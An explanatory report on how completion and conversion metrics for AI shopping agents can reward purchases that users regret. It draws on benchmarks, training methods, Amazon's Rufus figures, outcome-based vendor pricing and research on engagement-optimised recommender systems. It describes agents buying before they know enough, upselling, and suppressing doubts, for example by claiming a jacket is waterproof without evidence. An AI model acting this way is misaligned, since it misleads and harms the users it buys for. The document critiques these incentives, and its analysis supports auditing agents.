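# Completion-rate metrics and purchases that users regret: how to judge and replace the metrics used for consumer AI agents

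## What a completion metric counts and what it leaves out

A consumer agent is an AI system that searches, chooses, buys, books or cancels for a person. If someone asks for a television under a certain price, the agent compares models, picks one and, if it has a way to pay, orders it. Developers and retailers often judge such agents by how many transactions they complete. This measure counts every completed purchase as a success, including some that users would have turned down with a little more information. It is easy to collect and seems reasonable at first, since a user who asked for a television presumably wanted one.

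Agents that buy are still a small part of retail. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions for them. It also reports that AI assistants supplied less than 1% of retailers' web traffic. Forrester's *Consumers Aren't Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* describes an April 2026 survey of online adults in the US, the UK and Canada. Many would let an agent compare products, and some would let it fill the cart, but three-quarters were uncomfortable letting it buy and pay on its own, even if they could set spending limits in advance.

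### From request to payment

*A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce* (2026) distinguishes *agentic shopping*, which covers finding, comparing and recommending products, from *agentic commerce*, which covers the whole transaction, including checkout, payment and what happens after the purchase. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) divides the same process into finer steps: recommend, shortlist, add to cart, check out and purchase. At any point the agent can also look up more information, ask the user a question, or stop. The paper treats an agent as committed from the cart onwards, because it is then acting within the transaction and no longer only advising.

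*OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) describes the last steps of a purchase in ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on November 13, 2026 for some US subscribers. The user adds a card once. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, total and card, then approves with a check such as a fingerprint scan. The payment network then issues a token that stands in for the card, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real number. OpenAI expects users to eventually let the agent handle purchases entirely, within limits on spending, category or time period.

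A user who approves a list of items and a total agrees to a charge without necessarily learning whether, for example, the television works with their games console. By the time the approval screen appears, it may be too late to raise that question. So users can regret purchases that are recorded as approved.

Agents also fail to complete purchases for reasons unrelated to their judgement. Constantin notes that Amazon stops agents from buying on its platform, that United Airlines plans to block them from booking, and that fraud systems sometimes decline legitimate orders from agents. A completion rate therefore partly measures how many websites let the agent buy.

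### Whose agent it is

The agent may come from the buyer's side or the seller's side. *The Agentic Economy* (2025) calls agents that serve consumers "assistant agents" and those that serve businesses "service agents". The chat assistant on a shop's website is a service agent and covers that shop's products. A general-purpose assistant can go from shop to shop, often by imitating a human visitor.

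Tannenbaum (2026), in *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)*, contrasts an adviser, who attends to fit, uncertainty and the buyer's freedom to choose, with a seller, who qualifies the customer, answers objections and proposes a next step. The two jobs mostly coincide when the product fits, but they differ when it doesn't, when the terms are bad or when the full cost is unclear. A careful comparison of two laptops may be excellent advice and still count as a failure by every sales measure. Tannenbaum is affiliated with a company that monitors brands in AI answers, and the paper is more useful for this distinction than for its small experiments.

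Retailers tend to report on their own assistants in sales terms. PYMNTS's *BigCommerce and Firmly Hand Every Merchant a Walmart-Style AI Agent* (2026) describes shops putting agents on their own sites to keep customers and increase sales. Wahba cites a consultancy's estimate that Amazon's assistant supported $12 billion of extra sales in a year, and Walmart's statement that users of its assistant, Sparky, spent 35% more per order than the average customer. The Walmart figure is hard to interpret because higher spending per order could have several explanations. People with long shopping lists may be more likely to use Sparky, Sparky may help them find more of what they need, or it may talk them into buying things.

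A seller's agent does not have to harm the buyer. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which sellers' assistants raised sales and reduced returns, roughly the result we would expect if they were matching people to better products. Tannenbaum wants a seller's agent to recommend buying nothing when no product fits.

An agent the user picked may also serve someone else's interests. According to *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), conversational AI currently owes its users no fiduciary duty, which is a legal obligation to act in someone's best interest, such as a guardian's. *AI and Consumer Markets*, a briefing on UK law by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lists the concern that agents might have commercial reasons to steer the consumers they act for. Constantin reports that OpenAI takes no cut of Wallet purchases for now.

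### Completion, conversion and Goodhart's law

Developers of buyer-side agents mostly use the *completion rate*, the share of assigned tasks that an agent carries to the specified end state, such as a placed order. Shops mostly use the *conversion rate*, the share of visits or conversations that end in a sale. Its denominator includes visitors who were only looking, whereas the completion rate covers only tasks that people have given the agent. Neither rate measures what the buyer thinks of the purchase a week later.

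What a completion metric counts as success depends on the specified end state. If that state is "an order exists", an agent that stops to ask a sensible question fails. A test can also specify that no order should exist, because nothing on offer meets the need. The payments company Visa (2026) included such cases in a benchmark it released in November, which gave 22 models three attempts at each of 15 shopping scenarios. To pass, a model had to uncover all of the simulated customer's requirements through conversation and then make the right decision, which was sometimes to buy nothing.

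Models passed 57.2% of the runs, but 54% of the failed runs still ended in a purchase. About 23% of all runs therefore ended in a purchase that Visa scored as a failure, and all of these would have been successes in a plain count of orders. Some of those purchases may have suited the customer by luck, since a run also failed if the model bought without finding out everything it should have. Visa sells services for agent payments, so it has an interest in the subject. Even with these caveats, the gap between how often the models made a purchase and how often they made the right one is large here.

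A *proxy metric* is a quantity that people measure and optimise in place of the thing they care about. Completion is a proxy for serving the user well, and it works quite well for a clumsy agent, because an agent that gets lost before checkout hasn't served the user. Problems start when developers select for it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about British monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers rely on them for control. The popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on audit in British universities, as quoted in *Goodhart's Law*, FORRT's glossary entry for researchers.

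The developer of a shopping agent can raise its completion rate by fixing failures that prevent purchases users want, or by having the agent close sales it should have left open. Both kinds of purchase count equally toward the completion rate. As the agent improves, fewer wanted purchases remain to recover, so more of any further gain has to come from unwanted ones.

Ratings that users give on the spot have a similar problem. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a shopper who rates a chatbot straight after the conversation is predicting how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot has just shaped that prediction. Training on such ratings rewards the chatbot for making shoppers optimistic about their purchases. Goodhart's law can't be used to estimate the damage for any particular agent, though, and the damage can be small or absent, as with the seller-side assistants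 that raised sales while returns fell.

### How a completed purchase goes wrong

*Premature commitment* means completing a transaction before the agent has enough information about the options or what the user wants. Suppose a user who plays video games asks for a television, and the agent orders a well-reviewed set without asking what it is for. The set handles games badly. Wahba describes nearly the same case from Visa's test, in which many agents did not ask whether a television suited gaming.

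The agent can be right about the user's taste and still commit too early. Shimizu and colleagues describe a shopper who dislikes stiff, narrow shoes and an agent that finds a discounted sneaker with a wide toe. They write φ(p, u) for how well product p fits user u, on a scale from 0 to 1, and π(p, e, u) for the furthest step the agent may properly take without asking, given the evidence e. A high φ does not imply a high π. The sneaker may match the shopper's taste perfectly, but if the sale is final and no review mentions the fit, the agent has grounds to recommend the shoe and not yet to buy it. (Where exactly to draw the line between buying and asking is a separate question, which depends on price and urgency as well.)

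*Upselling* means steering a user to a more expensive item, an add-on or a subscription they didn't ask for. For example, a user asks for a cheap printer and ends up with a mid-range one and a monthly ink plan. Some upselling is welcome, and a user who forgot to ask for a cable may be grateful for the suggestion. Unlike premature commitment, upselling doesn't raise the completion rate. The printer order counts as one completion with or without the ink plan, unless the end state specifies exactly what the basket should contain. Measures such as revenue per order reward the extra, so an auditor who looks only at completion may miss the pressure to upsell.

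*Suppressed hesitation* occurs when an agent doesn't voice its own uncertainty, or talks down the user's doubts, so that a transaction goes through. Suppose a user wants a waterproof jacket and the listing has no information about waterproofing. The agent writes that the jacket is great in the rain and places the order. Or the user says they are unsure about the larger size, and the agent replies that most customers love it and moves to checkout. The jacket purchase is also premature, and the two faults will often occur together. An auditor can look for premature commitment by checking what the agent had found out before it bought, and for suppressed hesitation by checking what it told the user.

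### What counts as regret

A *regretted transaction* is a completed transaction that the user would wish they had not made if they knew what they had bought and on what terms. Someone who has never noticed that a free trial became a paid subscription feels no regret, but the transaction still counts if they would have refused it knowing the terms. Liang and colleagues used a simple version of this definition in an experiment. Buyers found out whether the item met their requirement, then chose to keep or return it, and a return counted as regret. Outside the laboratory, regret is harder to detect, and returns are only one sign of it.

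"Regret" has two other technical meanings in related literature. In learning theory, it is a shortfall against the best available policy. If V(T) is the total reward a learner collects over T rounds, and V*(T) is what the best fixed policy in some set would have collected, then the regret is V*(T) − V(T). This quantity doesn't depend on how the user feels. An agent that books a pleasant hotel when a slightly better one was available incurs regret even if its user is content. If every policy in the set would have led to a bad purchase, the learner's regret can be zero while the user is furious.

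Regret theory, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden set out in 1982, is an economic account of how people choose under uncertainty. In their account, a person values an option partly for what it brings and partly for how that will compare with what the rejected option would have brought. The theory concerns regret that people anticipate before they choose, whereas a regretted transaction is one that the buyer regrets after making the purchase.

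People can also regret not buying. Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a flight, the agent asks about luggage, and the fare is gone by the time the traveller answers. There is no order to return or dispute, so this regret would not be counted in a tally of regretted purchases. An agent that never bought anything would have a perfect record on such a tally. Asking for confirmation has a drawback even when the fare is still available, because, as Shimizu and colleagues observe, an agent that always asks turns every transaction back into work for the user.

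### A running example

In this invented example, two agents, A and B, handle the same 100 requests, each from a different user. In 67 cases, there is a purchase the user would stand by. In the other 33, there isn't, because nothing on sale fits, the agent would need to ask something first, or the user would do better to wait.

| Outcome per 100 requests | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases completed | 90 | 70 |
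| – wanted | 63 | 63 |
| – regretted | 27 | 7 |
| Requests left without a purchase | 10 | 30 |
| – wanted purchases missed | 4 | 4 |
| – justified non-purchases | 6 | 26 |

A *justified non-purchase* is a run in which the agent rightly asked, waited or declined to buy. Agent A's completion rate is 90% and agent B's is 70%, but the 20-point difference consists entirely of regretted purchases. The agents do equally well on requests where buying was right.

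The example may overstate the benefit of caution. Both agents miss the same four wanted purchases, but a real agent that asks more questions could lose some sales that its users would have been happy with. The example also leaves out requests where buying was right but the agent bought the wrong thing, and it counts a regretted cable the same as a regretted sofa.

Only 67 of the 100 requests call for a purchase, so an agent can exceed a completion rate of 67% only by making purchases that users regret. An agent with a 90% completion rate must have made at least 23 of these. Agent A reached 90% with 27, because it missed four purchases that users wanted.

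## Where the metric acts on an agent: training, release decisions, product tests and fees

A completion rate changes an agent's behaviour only when someone uses it to make a decision. Developers can use it as a training reward or to choose between versions of a model. Product teams use sales figures to decide which features to keep, and some vendors charge for each completed outcome. A company may do several of these at once, so an auditor who finds nothing wrong with the training reward could still find that the fee gives the vendor a reason to push for completions.

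To judge whether any of these uses is harmful, we need to know how sure an agent should be before it buys.

### When to buy, ask or decline

Let p be the probability that the user would stand by a purchase, knowing what they had bought and on what terms. Say that a purchase they stand by is worth g to them and a regretted one costs them l. Buying is then worth pg − (1 − p)l on average, and declining is worth zero. The agent should buy when

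p > l / (g + l).

Suppose g is $10 and l is $30, with l larger because the user must either go to the trouble of returning a bad purchase or lose the money. The threshold is then 30/40, or 0.75, so an agent that is 70% sure the user would be happy with an item should not buy it.

If the agent instead receives a reward of 1 for each closed sale and 0 otherwise, buying earns 1 whatever p is. The threshold therefore falls to zero, and the agent does best by buying whenever it can.

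Often the agent can also ask the user first. Suppose answering takes time and attention that the user values at c = $1, and the answer settles whether they would stand by the purchase. The agent then buys only if they would, so asking is worth pg − c. Asking beats buying when the expected loss it prevents, (1 − p)l, is greater than c, and it beats declining when pg > c. With these numbers, the agent should ask when p is between 0.10 and about 0.97, buy above that range and decline below it.

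| p | Value of buying | Value of asking | Best for the user | Best under a reward of 1 per sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −$28.00 | −$0.50 | Decline | Buy |
| 0.50 | −$10.00 | $4.00 | Ask | Buy |
| 0.80 | $2.00 | $7.00 | Ask | Buy |
| 0.98 | $9.20 | $8.80 | Buy | Buy |

At p = 0.80, asking instead of buying gains the user $5 but loses the agent a fifth of a sale on average, because one user in five will say no. Under the sales reward, asking can never score higher than going straight to checkout.

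The range of p in which the agent should ask shrinks as questions become more annoying. With these values it disappears at c = $7.50, and above that the 0.75 threshold applies again. The threshold should also vary with the purchase. If a bad choice costs only $3, the agent can buy once p reaches about 0.23. Nobody knows g, l or p exactly, and many questions only partly resolve the uncertainty, so developers can use the rule only to set rough limits.

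### Training reward

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a high reward. If the reward is a closed sale, training favours any habit that tends to come before sales. These habits include using good product knowledge, but also skipping questions and sounding more confident than the evidence allows.

In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026), Zhang, Mao and colleagues at Renmin University and the Chinese retailer JD.com describe a two-stage training method based on a retailer's logs. The first stage uses only sessions that ended in a purchase. Given the conversation, the model writes a reply with a ranked list of products, and its reward depends on where the purchased item appears in the list. The score, NDCG@10, is 1 for first place, about 0.63 for second, 0.5 for third and 0 for anything outside the top ten. A reply in the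 wrong format, including one with too few recommendations, scores −1.

This is milder than a reward per sale because the model only has to predict a purchase that has already happened, so it can't increase its reward by pressing anyone to buy. But the data for this stage contains no session in which a user sensibly bought nothing, and the reward has no term for returns. A television bought in March and returned in April still counts as the right answer. A reply that recommended nothing because nothing fitted would presumably receive the −1 penalty.

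The second stage also uses conversations that did not end in a purchase. If a user complains that a suggestion is over their stated budget, a language model classifies the complaint, and a copy of the agent that can see the complaint acts as a teacher. Training moves the original agent towards the reply the teacher favours. The agent therefore learns from some of the user's doubts, but Zhang and colleagues discard cases where the user changes the subject or abandons the task because, in their view, these reveal little about the quality of the recommendation. Some of those users probably left because nothing on offer suited them, a case that a purchase-based reward already misses.

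An auditor should ask for the complete reward formula, including penalties, the rule that decides which sessions enter the training data, and how long the developer waits before labeling a purchase a success. If that label becomes final on the day of the order, a later return can't change it. The auditor can then run the model from before and after this training on the same requests, including some where buying would be wrong, and compare how often each version buys. Experiments that train models on sales or immediate approval give more direct evidence of how large the effect can be.

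### Choosing between versions

A completion metric can shape an agent even if it is never used in training. Many companies buy access to a model, write their own instructions for it and try several combinations of model and instructions. If they release whichever combination completes the most purchases, they select for whatever made that number high.

When candidate agents make about the same number of wanted purchases, ranking them by completion rate puts those with the most regretted purchases at the top. In the running example, a company using this ranking would release agent A and reject agent B.

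The strength of this effect depends on the size of the test. On 100 requests, a completion rate of 70% has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so a gap of two or three points between versions could easily be luck. A company that compares versions on a million live requests can detect much smaller differences and choose versions based on them. If it does so for a dozen releases in a row, the agent may drift a long way towards buying too readily without anyone intending it.

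For this channel, an auditor needs the results for every candidate, including the ones the company rejected. Each candidate's score should be split between requests where a purchase was right and requests where it wasn't, as the scenarios in Visa's benchmark allow. The auditor should also ask whether the company has ever passed over the version with the highest completion rate, and why. A company that has never done so may have no working check on over-buying, or it may have been lucky and never needed one.

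### Product tests and the Rufus figures

In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a product to two random groups of users and compares the results. Product teams use these tests to make decisions about the product around the model, such as where the assistant appears, when it suggests extras and how many confirmation screens there are. If the company picks the version with the higher conversion rate, it will keep changes that help people find things, but also changes that remove a pause in which some buyers would have decided not to buy.

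The best evidence on this channel is fairly reassuring. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven randomised experiments on a large cross-border shopping platform between September 2023 and June 2024. The platform added generative AI to tasks such as answering questions before a sale, interpreting searches and writing product descriptions. In the five experiments with detailed sales data, the effects ranged from nothing detectable in advertising to a 16.3% increase from the pre-sale chatbot, with gains of around 2–3% for search and product descriptions. The chatbot's increase is relative to a control group that had no live help.

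Conversion rose by 1% to 22%, while average cart value hardly changed, which is some evidence against upselling. Return rates and customer ratings got no worse, and in some cases improved. Fang and colleagues treat conversion as a standard measure of consumer experience, which seems defensible on this platform.

The experiments measured short-run effects, and they can't separate the effect of better information from that of more persuasive text. The largest gains came from newer, less active and lower-spending customers, who may have needed the help most or may have been easier to persuade. Two of the researchers were consultants to the platform during the project, and one was an employee.

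A stable return rate can also hide a problem when the increase in sales is small. Suppose buyers usually return 10% of orders but 20% of the extra orders that a new feature brings in. If the feature raises orders by 2%, the overall return rate rises only to about 10.2%, which a team could dismiss as noise. If it raises orders by 16%, the rate reaches about 11.4%. An auditor can calculate the return rate on the extra orders by comparing two groups of equal size, one with the feature and one without, and dividing the difference in returns by the difference in orders. This assumes that the feature doesn't change returns on the other orders.

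Amazon's public figures for its own assistant are harder to interpret. Amazon launched the assistant as Rufus in 2024 and renamed it Alexa for Shopping in May 2026. According to Amazon, customers who use it while shopping are over 60% more likely to buy something on that trip. In its results for the fourth quarter of 2025, Amazon said Rufus had helped deliver nearly $12 billion in incremental annualised sales.

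The 60% figure compares people who used the assistant with people who didn't, and shoppers choose which group they are in. Someone who asks whether a particular blender can crush ice is probably closer to buying one than someone scrolling through kitchenware.

Self-selection of this kind could produce the whole difference. In a hypothetical example, shoppers who have come to buy something do so half the time and those just browsing buy 10% of the time, whether or not they use the assistant. If 55% of the assistant's users have come to buy, against 25% of everyone else, then 32% of users and 20% of non-users make a purchase, so users are 60% more likely to buy.

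The true effect may still be large, and could even exceed 60% if people mostly turn to the assistant when they are stuck. But there are signs that its users tend to be people who already mean to buy. Sensor Tower, a data company, reports in its blog post *Scroll to Sold* that Rufus users were 2.74 times more likely to buy, and interprets this as a sign of high intent. It also reports that conversion rose from 26% to 35% in early 2025, when shoppers came back after the holidays with specific things to get.

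The $12 billion figure has a different problem, which is how Amazon attributes sales to Rufus. *Amazon says its AI shopping assistant Rufus is so effective* (Smith, 2025) explains how Amazon arrived at its earlier estimate of $10 billion, and the later figure presumably uses the same method. Amazon tracks what it calls "downstream impact" using a seven-day rolling attribution window. If a shopper asks Rufus about running shoes on Monday and orders a pair on Thursday, Amazon can credit the sale to Rufus.

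A window of this kind picks up people who take a few days to decide, whom a single-session count would miss. It doesn't establish that the chat caused the order, because a runner who was going to buy the shoes anyway counts too. To call the sales "incremental", Amazon has to estimate what people would have bought without Rufus. PPC Land, a trade publication, notes that the calculation depends on assumptions about customer behaviour and attribution, and puts the total at roughly $40 per user per year.

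Seven days is also a short window for detecting regret. If the runner sends the shoes back after two weeks, the return falls outside it. An auditor would want to know whether Amazon subtracts such returns from the total.

More recent figures mostly concern the size of orders. In April 2026, Modern Retail's *Amazon says its AI shopping assistant is gaining traction* (2026) still gave the 60% figure. For the second quarter, Retail Dive (2026) reported that more than 350 million people had used the assistant in the past 12 months, and that US users spent 40% more per order than non-users. By the end of October, the numbers were 400 million and 50%, according to Constantin's *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (2026). The spending figures have the same problem as Walmart's figure for Sparky, because people may turn to the assistant for larger orders. For instance,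 Amazon suggests asking it for everything needed for a child's birthday party, which will produce a large order without any upselling.

Advertising gives Amazon another reason to encourage these conversations. Since November 2025 it has offered sponsored prompts, which are suggested questions about a brand that lead shoppers into a chat with Rufus. Nearly 20% of shoppers who interact with such a prompt keep talking about the brand, according to Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, quoted in Modern Retail. Smith cites a report that Amazon's internal profit projections for Rufus included revenue from adverts in its answers. A team could therefore keep a feature for its advertising revenue even if it did not increase sales.

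Amazon could rule out self-selection by offering the assistant to a random group of shoppers and comparing everyone in that group with everyone outside it, whether or not they used the assistant. Comparing only the shoppers who chose to use it would bring the problem back. An auditor should ask for the full comparison, with returns and cancellations counted after the return period has ended. A list of the company's tests, with the measure used to decide each one, would also help. If conversion and returns both rose in a test, the auditor should find out which of them the company used to decide the outcome.

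### The vendor's fee

Some vendors of AI agents charge by result. Sierra, which builds customer-service agents for businesses, describes its approach in *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents*. The client pays when the agent achieves an outcome that the two companies agreed on in advance. There is usually no charge if the conversation ends unresolved or the agent has to escalate the case. Sierra's examples of billable outcomes are a resolved support conversation, a saved cancellation, an upsell and a cross-sell (the sale of a related product).

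A saved cancellation occurs when a customer comes to cancel but ends up staying. If that customer had sent their own agent to cancel, the same event would count as a failed task. Whether staying is good for the customer depends on why they stayed. The vendor's agent may have corrected a billing mistake that made them want to leave, or it may have made one offer after another until they gave up. The vendor can bill for both unless the contract distinguishes between them.

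The strength of the incentive depends on the difference between fees. Suppose a vendor earns $2 if the customer stays and $2 if the agent processes the cancellation properly. The vendor then has no direct financial reason to prefer either result. If the fees are $5 and $1, the vendor earns $4 more from each customer who stays than from each who cancels. A list of billable outcomes without prices therefore can't show how strong the incentive is.

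Sierra argues, largely correctly, that outcome-based pricing aligns its incentives with its client's, but the client's customer is not a party to the contract. Other pricing methods also have problems. A company that pays for each employee's access to software pays even when nobody uses it, and a vendor that charges per conversation earns more when customers have to come back. Sierra also offers mixed pricing, in which an agent that only greets and directs customers might cost a fixed amount per conversation.

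A fee affects a model only when the vendor's staff respond to it. Sierra says it keeps optimising its agents after deployment to increase clients' savings, revenue and profitability, and it presents this work as part of its pricing model. So the fee tends to act through training, release decisions and product tests, as engineers choose data, versions and features that produce more billable outcomes.

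The auditor should get the price of each outcome, including those that earn the vendor nothing, and the exact definitions, such as how long a customer has to stay before a cancellation counts as saved. The auditor should also find out whether the vendor refunds the fee if the customer returns the add-on or cancels a month later. A fee tied to purchases that buyers keep would have this built in. A count of saved cancellations doesn't show how many times customers had to ask to leave, so the auditor should also read a sample of conversations from the point where the customer first asks.

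### When a completion metric is good enough

Completion metrics have practical advantages. An order confirmation is easy to log, and two auditors will agree on whether it exists. It is available within seconds, whereas evidence from returns takes weeks and surveys take up users' time. These advantages matter most while an agent is still unreliable and mostly fails before reaching checkout.

Under the buying rule, with g at $10 and l at $30, a higher completion rate helps users overall only if they stand by more than 75% of the extra purchases. A repair to a broken checkout probably meets that threshold easily. Replacing agent B with agent A fails the test because users regret all of the extra purchases. A developer could keep using completion rate, which is easy to measure, for daily work and occasionally check a sample of the extra purchases.

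Completion also suits tasks that the user has fully specified. If someone asks for their usual coffee, in the same size and at the same price, p is probably above 0.97, and the agent should order it. Ordering then both earns the sales reward and serves the user's interest. This holds only if the instruction is still current and covers everything that matters to the user, including the terms of sale. Amazon's auto-buy feature, for example, orders an item once it falls to a price the customer has set. Amazon says customers save an average of 20% per purchase this way, and they can cancel for free within 24 hours. But a request can stay active for six months, and by then the customer may have bought the item elsewhere.

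Another argument is that the market punishes bad sales. Returns cost retailers money, and disappointed customers shop elsewhere, so a company that cares about its profits should not want an agent that sells people the wrong things. How well this works depends on how many regretted purchases actually cost the seller something. Say the seller earns m on a purchase that causes no trouble and loses k on one that leads to a return or a lost customer, and let r be the share of regretted purchases that do so. The seller profits from a sale on average when

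p > 1 − m / (r(m + k)).

With m at $10 and k at $30, the seller's threshold is 0.75, the same as the user's, if every regretted purchase has this consequence. If only half do, the threshold falls to 0.5. If a quarter or fewer do, it is zero, and the seller profits on average from selling to everyone.

The argument is therefore strongest for goods that buyers inspect on arrival and can return cheaply, from a shop they use often. The stable return rates found by Fang and colleagues are consistent with this, although their experiments were too short to show whether customers left later. The argument is weaker for cheap items that aren't worth sending back and for subscriptions that people have forgotten. It also fails if the cost falls on someone other than the people running the agent. A vendor that collects a fee for each upsell and keeps it after a refund has little reason to care about returns,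 and a product team that reports its sales after seven days may never see them.

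## What recommender systems optimised for engagement show

Recommender systems choose which posts, videos or products a person sees. Companies have tuned them on user behaviour for well over a decade and have learned a fair amount about when that behaviour misleads. YouTube, for example, was optimising for clicks when it added watch time to the target in 2012. Clicks fell at first, but more users kept coming back in the long run. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) collect this and similar cases in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, drawing on a workshop with people from seven large platforms.

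Most of this evidence comes from feeds, where users spend time rather than money. Airbnb, Alibaba and the fashion retailer Zalando have published work on cancelled bookings and returned goods, which is closer to the problem a shopping agent faces.

### How more engagement can leave users worse off

Meta has described users who like a post and then ask to see less. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such users to a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest wants a refill, when the guest hopes someone will take the bowl away.

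Their model splits the user into an impulsive side and a reflective side, and treats the reflective side's preferences as the real ones. The platform shows one item after another. If an item hooks the impulsive side, the user goes to the next without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to continue. It also decides whether to open the app, knowing what tends to happen afterwards.

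Let v be the average value of an item while the user still wants more, and w what the user could have got from spending that time elsewhere. Let q be the chance, after each item, that the user still wants more, and h the chance that an item hooks them. A visit then has two phases. In the first, the user is glad to be there. It lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each is worth v − w. In the second, the user has had enough but carries on for as long as the items keep hooking them. That lasts another h/(1 − h) items on average, and each one costs w and gives nothing back. Adding the phases together gives

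session length = 1/(1 − q) + h/(1 − h)

net benefit = (v − w)/(1 − q) − hw/(1 − h).

If the net benefit would be negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero. Suppose v is 3, w is 1 and q is 0.8, so the user wants five items on average.

| h | Unwanted items | Session length | Net benefit to user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
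| 0.95 | – | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

The platform can measure session length but not net benefit. As h rises from 0 to 0.9, session length nearly triples while the user's net benefit falls by nine-tenths. Just past 0.9 the user stops using the platform altogether, and its engagement data, which had risen steadily until then, would not explain why.

Longer sessions can also mean that users benefit more. If h stays at 0 and q rises from 0.8 to 0.9, sessions double to ten items and the net benefit doubles too. In practice, the two kinds of change often happen together, because content that hooks people may also be content they enjoy more. Suppose v is 3 + h instead of a constant 3. As h rises, sessions keep getting longer, but the net benefit climbs from 10 to about 11.5 when h is near 0.55, returns to 10 when h reaches 0.8, and falls quickly after that.

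Kleinberg and colleagues prove that engagement is a nearly safe target if no content is very hooking and all of it has roughly the same value. They don't measure how often real platforms meet those conditions, so their model can't be used to estimate how much harm engagement ranking does. It does show that a platform can harm users without being greedy, because the platform in the model aims to make its users happy but has only their behaviour to go on. A browser plug-in that re-ranked a feed on the user's behalf, using only their past activity, would have the same problem, as would a buyer-side agent that learned someone's tastes from their late-night purchases.

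A rising completion rate is ambiguous in the same way as a longer session.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether a real ranking algorithm gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US Twitter users, who each installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then went through both sets in a random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

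Overall, Twitter users rated the engagement algorithm's choices slightly higher than tweets from a chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the political tweets it picked 0.18 standard deviations lower, and those tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with engagement ranking, so measuring time spent would not have revealed the problem.

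The effects are modest, and the sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. Still, the overall average looks mildly reassuring even though the ranking did worse than no ranking at all in one category. An auditor of a shopping agent should expect a similar pattern and split the results by type of purchase. An agent that does well on groceries, which make up most orders, could do badly on subscriptions without much effect on the average.

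Milli and colleagues also tried ranking by stated preferences. They gave each tweet 1 point if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want more, then kept the top ten of the roughly twenty tweets they had for each person. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than those in the engagement ranking, and they made readers happier.

It also had the side effect of removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, which accounted for almost all of the fall in partisanship. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, but hostility towards the other side stayed about the same, so people had, in effect, asked for less criticism of themselves. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without such hostility largely avoided this.

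The side effect may partly reflect the small pool of tweets. The engagement algorithm had picked half of them, and civil tweets from the other side may have been rare. A later study of young adults, *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), had participants arrange their own news feeds. These feeds resembled an engagement-maximising feed less than random orderings did, yet exposed participants to opposing views about as much.

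Shoppers can also prefer not to hear things they need to know. Someone who really wants a sofa may give a lower rating to an assistant that mentions it won't fit through the door. Replacing completion rates with approval ratings could therefore teach an agent to leave out bad news.

The way a system asks for preferences also matters. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), 48% of participants preferred a feed built from an interview about what they wanted, while 29% preferred the baseline feed. When participants instead set out their preferences through a structured manual process, 33% preferred the resulting feed and 28% preferred the baseline, a difference that could easily be chance. This is some evidence that an agent can learn more about what users want by interviewing them than by giving them a form.

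### Surveys and other signals

Engagement is a useful signal, and users spend less time on platforms that drop it. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Platforms have had more success adding other signals to engagement than replacing it.

Some of those additions reduce engagement at first but increase it later. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook removed some of its quality checks, such as the one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and then increased.

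Platforms typically test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. In both of these cases, a test of that length would have supported the wrong decision. A shopping agent that asks more questions could likewise lose sales in its first month but gain customers over a year, and a two-week test would detect only the loss.

Many platforms also survey users about particular items, for instance by asking whether a video was worth their time. Few people answer, so the platforms train models to predict how everyone else would have answered and use the predictions in ranking. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop did this. One reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, so they explained around 4% of the variation. A signal this weak can still be useful across billions of views, but it would be a poor basis for an agent's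 decision about a single purchase, such as a washing machine.

Complaints are even scarcer than survey answers. Deng and Xiong (2024), who work at TikTok, note that ranking algorithms tend to give more weight to positive feedback because there is so much more of it. On Facebook, people use negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Even so, when Facebook trained a model to predict dislikes and used it in ranking, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% and inflammatory viral content fell by 8–10%.

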